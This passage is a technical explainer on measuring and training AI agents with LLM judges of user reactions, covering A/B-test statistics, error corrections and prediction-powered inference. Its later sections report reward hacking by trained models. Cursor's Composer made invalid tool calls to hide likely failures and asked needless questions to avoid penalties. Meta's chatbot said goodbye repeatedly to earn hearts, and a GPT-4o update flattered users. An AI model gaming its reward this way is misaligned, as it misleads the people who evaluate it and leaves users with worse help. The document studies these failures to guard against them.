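The rows for Hassan and for Baumann and colleagues are probably too optimistic, because their rates come from checking the judges against outside readers rather than users' own ratings. But even with Potteiger's judge, a large company can quickly collect the 22,200 conversations needed.

If the judge gives scores instead of yes-or-no labels, the test needs about 1/r² times as many conversations as one in which every user leaves a rating, where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and users' ratings. On OpenHands, o3's correlation was 0.22, so a test with o3 as the judge needs about 21 times as many.

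But users rated only about 5% of OpenHands sessions, so the judge can score about 20 times as many sessions as users did. The larger number of sessions roughly offsets the noise in the judge's scores, so o3's scores for every session would compare two versions about as precisely as the few real ratings. In general, judging every session is more precise than relying on ratings if r² is larger than the share of sessions users rate. At the consumer goods firm that Hong and Potteiger studied, r² was 0.42 and customers rated 6% of sessions, so the judge's scores were worth about seven times as many ratings as the firm had. All of this assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes with both versions.

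### When the judge makes different mistakes with each version

Suppose the judge now labels 36% of version A's dissatisfied users as satisfied, while its other error rates stay the same. Version A's score becomes 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.36 = 70.3%, slightly above version B's 70.15%, so the judge ranks the worse version higher.

This is differential error, and a small amount can erase version B's observed lead of 1.65 points. About 30% of version A's users are dissatisfied, so the lead would disappear if the judge mislabelled an extra 5.5% of them. A change in sensitivity has more effect because satisfied users are more common. The lead would also disappear if the judge recognised version A's satisfied users 2.4 points more often than version B's.

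Several ordinary product changes could cause differences of this size. A politer agent may get politer complaints, which the judge misses more often. An agent that finishes more tasks on the first attempt changes which users reply. An agent that asks more clarifying questions gets more replies such as "no, the other file", which a judge may read as corrections even if the user is happy to answer.

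The differences Cursor reports are small enough that a slight change in the judge's accuracy between models could produce them. When Cursor tested an improved coding model, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. If about 30% of follow-ups had been dissatisfied before, and the figure is a relative change, the fall was about 0.9 percentage points. The same fall would appear if the judge recognised satisfied users 1.3 percentage points more often with the new model, even if users were no more satisfied. Nothing suggests that this happened, and code retention also favoured the new model, but the judge's result alone can't rule it out.

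Collecting more data doesn't help, because it brings the measured difference closer to its expected value, which here has the wrong sign. With 12,500 conversations per version, the measured difference has a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so version A's false lead of 0.15 points would look like a tie. With about 1.5 million conversations per version, the company would have an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result favouring the worse version.

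### Two cases where the scores pointed the wrong way

In a real example, Chen and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-5 among OpenHands users and had GPT-5-mini check the users' messages for signs of seven kinds of failure. Signs of all seven were less common with GPT-5. The messages suggested unfinished work in 35% of GPT-5 sessions and 46% of Claude sessions, and a misunderstood request in 18% and 28%, respectively. Users still gave GPT-5 lower ratings.

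Users also sent fewer messages to GPT-5, an average of 13.5 per session compared with 19.2 for Claude. Chen and colleagues suggest that they often gave up earlier, which would leave them fewer chances to complain. GPT-5's apparent advantage on unfinished work disappears after dividing by the number of messages, with 2.6 flagged sessions per 100 messages for GPT-5 and 2.4 for Claude. Only two of the seven differences were statistically significant, so the evidence that GPT-5 drew fewer complaints is modest. Still, a company that counted only complaints would have had some reason to choose GPT-5, even though its users liked Claude more.

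Fiedler found a clearer reversal in output judging. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge model, Mistral Large, received each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct one. In biology, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, but the judge scored Gemma at 69.9% and Qwen at 82.6%. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen's false lead ran from 7.9 to 17.3 points, so the wrong ranking looked conclusive.

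Fiedler tested two judges on four subjects. The raw scores favoured the wrong model in five of the eight comparisons, and in four of those five the confidence interval excluded a tie. Two of the five were in mathematics, where the models truly differed by only 0.3 points.

This was a hard test for a judge because the values of J were between 0.09 and 0.67 and the two models came from different developers. Two versions of an agent that use the same model probably produce more similar work and get more similar replies, so a judge's errors on the two versions should be more alike. Comparing agents built on different models is closer to Fiedler's experiment.

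A measured gap that matches the true one can also be misleading. In law, Mistral Large overestimated both models' accuracy by about 39 points but measured the gap between them as 2.5 points, almost exactly the true 2.6. Fiedler attributes this to luck. With J below 0.2, the measured gap would have shrunk to about half a point or less if the judge's error rates had been the same for both models, so a difference in error rates must have made up the rest.

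### Correcting a measured rate

If a company knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the measured rate to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For version A in the first example, this gives (0.685 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.55 = 0.70, the correct answer.

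Baumann and colleagues found that developers pushed back after about 46% of prompts. Their judge agreed with 79% of the gold labels on whether a message was pushback. The formula needs separate error rates for messages with and without pushback, which the 79% figure combines. If the judge was equally accurate on both kinds of message, the true rate is about 43%, close to the measured one.

But about half of the gold messages were pushback, and with that split, other combinations of error rates also give 79% accuracy. If the judge detected 95% of pushback but correctly labeled only 63% of other messages, the true rate of pushback would be about 15%. It would be about 70% if those two figures were swapped. If the 100 gold messages were a random sample, the human labels alone would put the true rate at about 50%, give or take 10 points.

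*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Rogan–Gladen correction for language-model judges and adds a confidence interval for it. The interval has to account for uncertainty in both the measured rate, which the company estimates from one sample of conversations, and the error rates, which it estimates from another, usually much smaller sample. Dividing by J magnifies the uncertainty from both samples.

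With too few gold labels, the correction can give impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether the titles that AI models recommended were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the paper estimated specificity from only three gold examples of missing titles, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured how often different reviewers of a scientific paper raised similar points, using a judge with a sensitivity of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out of 94. Its confidence intervals allowed for the uncertainty in both rates. The paper states its main assumption, that the judge's error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs it labelled.

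### Why the correction doesn't settle an A/B test

Correcting both versions' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity divides the observed difference by J. This restores the size of the difference but can't change which version is ahead. If the judge's errors differ between versions, the shared correction also magnifies the resulting error in the difference. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it turned Gemma's false deficit of 12.7 points into one of 33 points.

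The company can instead estimate the error rates separately for each version, but this takes many gold labels. Even with unlimited judged conversations, the corrected rate for version A, using the judge from the first example, would have about 2.4 times the variance of a simple average of the gold labels, so the company would do better to use that average and ignore the judge.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is the better choice. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and higher when the true rate is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, met this condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark, so whether a judge qualifies depends on the task as well as the judge.

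### Combining a few ratings with many predictions

Prediction-powered inference uses the judge without assuming that it makes the same errors with both versions. It starts from the average of the real ratings and adjusts it with the judge's predictions:

estimate = average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

Suppose users gave one version an average of 4.0 stars, while the judge predicted 3.5 for those sessions and 3.3 for the unrated ones. The judge is half a star too harsh, but this error affects both predictions, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. The difference is evidence that the unrated sessions went 0.2 stars worse. With λ = 1, the estimate is 4.0 − 0.2 = 3.8 stars.

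*PPI++* (2023) introduced λ, the weight given to the judge's predictions. The estimate is unbiased for any value of λ, so researchers can choose the one that gives the narrowest confidence interval. If the predictions are useless, λ falls to about 0 and the estimate uses almost only the ratings. A bad judge therefore does little harm to this estimate, but it can make the Rogan–Gladen correction very unstable.

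Chen and colleagues' method, PULSE, calculates this estimate separately for each version and subtracts one from the other. If the judge is harsher on one version, that version's own ratings correct for it. In Fiedler's eight comparisons, a variant of the method with separate gold labels for each model never produced a confident result in the wrong direction, but it overestimated Gemma's lead in biology at about 15 points instead of 4.8.

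The protection depends on the rated sessions being typical of all sessions with that version. When Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions on the 15 features their predictor used, only the number of user messages differed much, with more in the rated sessions. They couldn't compare how satisfied users were in the two groups, the difference that would matter most.

Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference can also go wrong if the gold labels come from a group with a different true satisfaction rate, such as users of an older version. It therefore needs fresh ratings for every version. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works with such labels, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed.

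### PULSE's A/B tests

Chen and colleagues ran four A/B tests on OpenHands. Each lasted two to three weeks and collected at least 150 ratings per version. Two compared language models. The third showed users the agent's plan as a task list, and the fourth changed how long a session could run before the agent summarised its older steps to save memory. The table gives the percentage difference in satisfaction, with 95% confidence intervals.

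| Change | Ratings only | Ratings and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9 (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0 (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5 (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9 (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| No plan to visible plan | +5.3 (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1 (1.4 to 4.9) |
| Memory setting | +3.2 (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8 (−1.6 to 13.2) |

The predictions didn't change the direction of any result, but they made the intervals 39.5% narrower on average. With ratings alone, only the comparison with GPT-5 was statistically significant, but adding the predictions made the first three comparisons significant.

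The narrowing is much larger than the theory allows for such a weak predictor. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that, with the best λ, the variance falls by a share equal to the square of a correlation. When sessions are independent, this is the correlation between predictions and ratings, slightly reduced because the number of unrated sessions is limited. PULSE's random forest had a correlation of 0.29, and OpenHands had about 20 unrated sessions for each rated one, so the intervals should have been about 4% narrower. Narrowing them by 40% would take a correlation of about 0.8.

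Chen and colleagues say that the reduction varied because the forest explained the ratings better in some tests than in others. Another possible reason is that they trained the forest on the same ratings they later combined with its predictions. A random forest can fit its training examples very closely, which would make its predictions look far more accurate for the rated sessions than they would be for new ones.

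Results from the other predictors fit this explanation. A logistic regression, which is much less able to memorise individual ratings, had a correlation of 0.24 and narrowed the intervals by 3% to 6%. A third model, with a correlation of 0.27, narrowed them by 1% to 51%. Small differences in correlation can't easily explain such large jumps.

If the true narrowing was about 4%, the first and third results in the table would no longer be significant. The preference for Claude Sonnet 4 over GPT-5 would still hold, as it did with ratings alone. Researchers could settle the question by training the predictor on one set of ratings and calculating the intervals with another.

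The gain is only 4%, even though o3's scores alone could be about as precise as the ratings, because prediction-powered inference doesn't assume that the judge makes the same errors with both versions. Using the scores alone requires that assumption, and with a weak judge, dropping it loses most of the extra precision.

### Checking for differential error

The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of conversations from each version, then compare the judge's sensitivity and specificity between versions. The annotators shouldn't know which version they are reading or what the judge decided. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges could have biased the human labels towards it.

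In the same study, the judge reassuringly showed no clear sign of favouring the one model that came from its own developer. It underestimated the measured rate by 4.1 points for that model and 3.9 points for the other three, a difference well within chance. The judge made 24 mistakes in total, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, so many of them cancelled out in the overall rate.

A small sample can only rule out large differences. To detect the change from 30% to 36% that reversed the first example, a company would need gold labels for nearly 1,000 dissatisfied users of each version. If 30% of users are dissatisfied, it would have to label about 3,300 conversations per version to find them, almost as many as the 3,600 it would need to compare the versions by gold labels alone. With 200 dissatisfied users per version, it could reliably detect a difference of about 13 points, which would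 change a version's score by about 4 points. A sample of that size gives some assurance that a version leading by more than 4 points is actually better, but little if the lead is only 1 or 2 points.

Finding no significant difference between the judge's errors on two models is weak evidence that the errors are equal. In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, the confidence interval for the difference in J between the two models included zero, yet the judge's verdicts still showed a significant gap between the models, which were practically tied.

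Outside readers can't tell whether one version's users hide their dissatisfaction more, so the company also needs users' own ratings for each version.

The company should use the same judge and prompt for both versions. It should also remove anything from the judge's input that identifies the version, such as a model name, and submit the two versions' conversations in mixed order so that any change in a hosted judge affects both equally.

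A company can test its experimental setup by randomly splitting users into two groups and giving both the same agent. At the usual significance level, about 5% of such tests should show a difference. If many more do, something is wrong with the assignment, the logging or the statistics.

This check involves no change to the agent, so it can't find errors that such a change would cause. To find those errors, the company could change the agent's manner but not its work, for example by making its closing messages friendlier. If the judge's score rises but users' ratings don't, the judge is probably responding to the effect of the agent's tone on users' messages. The company could also run a comparison where it already knows which version is better, such as the current agent against a much older one. If the judge doesn't favour the current agent, it is unlikely to detect a small improvement.

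**Analysis by user.** Conversations with the same person resemble one another, because some people complain about everything and others about nothing. If a company assigns users to versions but counts each conversation as independent, it will underestimate the role of chance. The number of conversations it needs grows by this factor:

1 + (conversations per user − 1) × correlation between one user's conversations

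With five conversations per user and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the first example requires 27,500 conversations per version instead of 12,500.

Chen and colleagues instead assigned each new conversation to a version at random, so the same person could use both. This spreads strict and generous users more evenly across the versions, but a bad experience with one version might affect how a person reacts to the other. Only about 13% of the people who left ratings did so in more than one session. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* adapts the method to data where each user contributes several conversations.

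A measure that doesn't depend on what users write can reveal a judge's mistake. In the OpenHands comparison, users pushed code in 61% of rated sessions with Claude Sonnet 4 and 45% of those with GPT-5. Users' ratings also favored Claude Sonnet 4, but the count of complaints favored GPT-5.

Retained code is another candidate and is fairly easy to measure. Baumann and colleagues traced which of the agent's lines remained when developers saved their work to the project. They checked 100 deletions by hand, and in 92 the code was truly gone. In the other eight, it had reappeared with changes or the saved code resembled it.

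But users may also keep code because they didn't look at it closely. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code, developers kept 70% of what it produced, compared with 63% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues warn that developers may have kept more because they checked less. An automated scan found about three times as many new security flaws per line in the code the agent wrote almost entirely. A company that judges versions by how much code users keep should also test or scan a random sample of code from each version.

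## Attempts to improve models with judged reactions

Researchers disagree about whether models improve when trained on users' reactions, as they should if the reactions carry information about the quality of the models' work. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training on the content of users' complaints helped models with short questions but hurt them on long, complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that complaints are very useful and that the automatic judges researchers use to measure their value underestimate it.

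### Training on what users complained about

Liu and colleagues used two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat's users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their chat logs, and LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to search the logs for messages that criticised the previous answer, then to write two new answers to each original request. It wrote one from the request alone and the other from the request, the old answer and the user's complaint.

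The researchers trained two small models on 20,000 answers, either all written without the complaint or all written with it. GPT-4 then graded the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on WildBench, whose requests come from real users and are about five times as long. The table gives the scores after each kind of training.

| Conversations | Model | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
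| LMSYS | Vicuna 7B | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral 7B | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna 7B | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral 7B | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Training on the complaints raised three of the four MT-Bench scores and lowered every WildBench score. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests are already detailed, and training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following the request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A model that learns to answer the first message with a vegan recipe will disappoint most other people who ask for pasta. Gemini 3 Flash classified only 48% of the real complaints it sorted as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. The earlier study by Liu and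 colleagues trained on both these complaints and those relevant only to some users.

The judge's errors may also have spoiled the training data. On 109 conversations that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. If it mistook an ordinary new request for a complaint, it rewrote a good answer to suit a different question. Because a weak judge selected the complaints, the poor WildBench scores don't show that real complaints are useless.

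### Planted errors

To get answers with known errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult questions and had Gemini 3 Flash write four faulty versions of each, every version with a different planted error, for a total of 2,000. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts is missing the condition that limits it to them, so it would delete every account. Gemini also wrote the complaint a user might send.

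Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, revised each faulty answer with and without the complaint. Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked whether each revision had fixed the error. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 real complaints, leaving out those that mattered only to one user.

Finally, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as an output judge. It saw the request and both revisions, but not the complaint, and chose the one it judged better. The last column of the table covers only the cases where the revision written with the complaint had fixed the error and the other had not.

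| Errors | Reviser | Fixed without complaint | Fixed with complaint | Judge chose the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Planted | Qwen3 8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% of 574 |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 |
| Real | Qwen3 8B | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 |

The planted complaints unsurprisingly helped, since they told the reviser what to change ("You put < instead of >"). In a smaller test, a bare "Wrong" also raised the share of errors fixed, by about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. A reaction judge that records only success or failure may therefore keep some of the useful information, though much less than the full message contains.

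The results on real complaints are much less certain than those on planted errors. Human annotators and Gemini agreed on whether a revision had fixed the problem with a kappa of 0.81 for planted errors, but only 0.24 for real complaints. In many of the 215 and 274 real cases, both answers or neither may have fixed the problem. The check also asked whether a revision did what the user wanted, which favours an answer written with knowledge of the complaint even if the user was mistaken. The output judge may therefore sometimes have been right to prefer the other answer. The researchers had no human verdicts on which revision was better, because people found the long, technical answers too hard to compare.

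The planted errors still reveal a weakness. With Gemini's revisions, the judge chose the answer that still contained the error in 39% of the 205 cases. But "can not detect" is too strong, because the judge preferred the original answer to its faulty copy at least 96.6% of the time. Those two texts differed only in the error, so it was easy to find. The revisions differed in many other ways, and the judge had no user complaint to help it locate the error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found signs that the judge favoured polished writing over a correction.

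This weakness can explain only part of the earlier result. Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to compare the new answers directly. On LMSYS, the answers written with the complaint won 19% of comparisons when the reward model wasn't given the complaint and 48% when it was. This is consistent with judges overlooking what users noticed. But GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, so a general bias against complaint-based answers doesn't explain why scores rose on one and fell on the other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models, so they haven't shown that better evaluation would reverse the WildBench result.

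### What a reaction can tell a judge

If Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right, a user's reaction gives a judge information that it often couldn't work out from the output. That information is most valuable for errors that the agent's own model can't find. To test this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one had fixed the planted error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it had been able to fix the error without a complaint, and 72.2% where it had needed one. A more capable judge can make up for some of this. On Qwen's revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 80.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for Qwen. But a company whose agent already uses one of the best models can't use a much better one as judge.

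Checking a reaction judge against an output judge would also be a mistake. If a user reports a fault that the output judge overlooks, the comparison will count the reaction judge's correct label as an error.

Some evidence suggests that behaviour other than messages also contains extra information. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 crowdworkers as they read answers from language models. Models that read only the text correctly predicted which of two answers a person preferred about 55% of the time, and adding the movement data raised this to 64%. The true gain is probably smaller, because the researchers chose the most useful features from the same data they used to measure accuracy.

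### Learning from rewritten answers

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had more success with complaints. When GPT-4o classified the messages in WildChat, 27% refined an earlier request or commented on the answer, and only 1% were praise. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote each criticised answer in light of the user's message. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to write the preferred one (here, the rewrite) and less likely to write the rejected one (the original).

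They also trained a model on rewrites made without the old answer or the complaint, which shows how much the complaint contributed. For the first column below, OpenAI's o3 used each user's earlier conversations to predict whether that user would prefer the trained model's answer to ChatGPT's original. The other columns are standard benchmarks.

| Training | Predicted user preference | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
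|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |

Training on the complaints added only 5.7 of the 19.5 percentage points gained in predicted user preference, and hardly anything on the benchmarks. This is plausible if complaints mostly reveal what a particular user wants. In a separate study, ten people each compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time, but they didn't compare the trained model with the one trained without complaints.

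The method also depended on an output judge. A reward model scored every rewrite, and the researchers discarded those that scored lower than the original, along with other low-quality examples. Training gained roughly 20 points with this filtering but only about 3 without it. One reason for the small gain may be that Llama's answers had replaced ChatGPT's in the training data, so users had complained about answers the model wasn't trained on. If output judges miss many real corrections, the filter must also have discarded some of the most valuable rewrites.

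To test reasoning, Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed to the faulty step in a mathematical solution without correcting it. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Human annotators had already marked the faulty steps, so these simulated complaints were much more reliable than a real user's would be.

### Learning without a label

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on users' messages without a judge. Their method asks how the model would have answered if it had known what the user would write next. For each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), it calculates:

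signal = log P(word | conversation, user's next message) − log P(word | conversation)

Here P is the probability the model gives to the word. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user writes "I said YES or NO only". With that message in its context, the model gives the extra words a much lower probability. This makes their signal negative, so training makes the model less likely to write them.

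The model treated a user's moving on to a new subject as neutral or as slight approval, whereas Cursor called it a "strong signal". When a simulated user asked for an email and then for the product of two numbers, the method's signal was close to zero throughout the email. Some other changes of subject produced a weakly positive signal.

Training Qwen3 8B on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which Shi and colleagues had selected with their satisfaction rubrics, raised its score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 49.3% to 51.9% and on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 14.0 to 15.5. The smaller Qwen3 4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the difficult prompts. Training Qwen3 8B on randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead raised its AlpacaEval score to only 50.7% and lowered its score on the difficult prompts to 13.4. A judge therefore seems useful for choosing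 training conversations, even if its labels aren't used in the training itself.

### Using the judge's label as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different answers, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes the reward directly from a judge of reactions. The judge reads what the agent did and what came next, such as a user's reply or an error trace, and votes +1, −1 or 0 several times. The majority vote becomes the reward. As with Cursor's rules of thumb, an error trace or a repeated request counts as failure.

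If a user's reply also explains what the agent should have done, the judge turns it into a short hint. The agent then learns from the difference the hint would have made to its answer, much as in the method above. In experiments with simulated users from several professions, the agent adapted to each user's preferences within about ten sessions. Simulated users are an easy test because they reliably react to what the agent did, which real users do not.

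### Why a good measure can make a bad reward

A study of Meta's chatbot shows how the same signal can work well for comparing models and badly for training them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that users can add to a message. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so the researchers trained a model to predict the chance of one from the conversation and the chatbot's answer. They scored ten versions of the chatbot, none trained to earn hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had measured in A/B tests. (With ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99.)

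They then combined the predicted chance of a heart with scores for helpfulness and safety in the reward. An A/B test compared versions trained with two different weights on that prediction with a version trained without it.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

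Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. As a result, the version trained with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original chatbot.

The predictions were still right, since real users did give more hearts, but the link between hearts and helpful answers had changed. Before training, nothing in particular led any version to say goodbye, so farewells had little effect on the comparison. Training then generated four answers to each prompt, kept the one with the best score and repeated this over thousands of steps. This made anything that reliably earned hearts more common, whether or not it helped the user.

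The same could happen with a judge that reads follow-up messages. Suppose a cheerful closing summary raises the share of favourable labels from 70% to 74%, while learning to fix a difficult kind of bug raises it to only 71%. The judge can still fairly compare two versions that lack the summary, but training will favour the summary because it earns more reward and is easier to learn. Training on a judge's labels therefore selects for the differential error described in the previous section.

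The study used a model to score helpfulness, and part of the drop in scores may reflect the smaller share of training devoted to helpfulness. The repeated farewells are clearer evidence that the chatbot had learned to change users' reactions without improving its answers.

### How Cursor's agent avoided bad rewards

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. According to Jackson and colleagues, in each round Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, turns their responses into rewards and produces a new version, which takes about five hours in total. Cursor tests the new version on its benchmarks before releasing it. The rewards are noisy, so each round needs a lot of data. Cursor also tries to train each version on reactions to that version, partly because using older data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

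Composer learned two ways to avoid a bad reward. One was to make invalid tool calls, which are badly formed requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded examples containing these calls, so Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail, and those failures didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward came from the edits, and code it hadn't written couldn't earn a penalty. Cursor doesn't publish the reward, but a simple version shows the problem. Suppose a good edit earns +1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. If an edit has a probability p of being good, its expected reward is:

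p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

The expected reward for attempting a task is negative if the agent would fail more than half the time, so the agent earns more by asking a question, even when the request is clear. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward.

In both cases, the agent gained by moving its failures to where the reward didn't count them. Even a judge that read every remaining message correctly would not have prevented this. Sessions without a follow-up message create a similar problem, since an agent could improve its average by making dissatisfied users more likely to leave without replying.

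The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training an agent with simulated users who left out information, so that it would learn to ask for what was missing. The agent then began to ask unnecessary questions in other conversations. Its developers added one penalty for unnecessary content and another for withholding an answer, and weighted each according to how often human annotators agreed with it. Meta's chatbot had instead asked too few questions, so what a model learns to overdo depends on the reward.

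Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to hide, because people with work to do will complain when the agent stops being useful. This argument is good for broken tool calls and needless questions, but much weaker for behaviour that users like, because they are unlikely to complain about it.

### Flattery

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in late April 2025 and began to withdraw the update within days. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had kept flattery in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable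 answers.

OpenAI had run A/B tests before the release, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were good. The A/B tests used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so they relied partly on the same signal that had helped to train the model. A version that has learned to earn approval tends to do well in such a test. Users gave these ratings explicitly, so even a judge that interpreted their messages perfectly could have made the same mistake.

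OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the other changes, which included using memories from earlier conversations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

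Approval can conflict with safety as well as honesty. Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praised a model for answering harmful requests, and Han and colleagues' heart predictor gave low scores to some justified refusals. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. A company that trains on reactions therefore needs other rewards or limits that users' approval can't override.

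### Comparing versions after training on reactions

An A/B test of users' reactions is weaker evidence of improvement when the company trained the new version on such reactions. When Cursor gave its agent a search tool, it had not trained the agent to get satisfied replies from users, so a fall in dissatisfied follow-ups was reasonable evidence of better work. The later test of Composer found a slightly larger fall, but Cursor had trained that model on users' responses. Retained edits are not fully independent evidence either, because part of the training reward came from edits. An agent could get a larger share of its edits to survive by attempting only safe ones, while doing less of what users ask.

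A company can reduce this problem by keeping at least one measure, such as tests of the finished code, out of training and using it only to compare versions. It should also track simple behaviours that the reward might distort, such as how often the agent makes an edit, asks a question or ends the conversation. Cursor discovered the needless questions this way. Counting farewells would have exposed the change in Meta's chatbot even at the lower weight, where "bye" was already almost three times as common although the researchers saw no obvious misbehaviour.

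The same risk arises without training, but more slowly. If a company tries hundreds of prompts and product changes and keeps those the judge scores highest, it also selects for changes that raise the judge's scores without improving the work. Each A/B test has a much smaller effect than a round of training, but the effects can add up.
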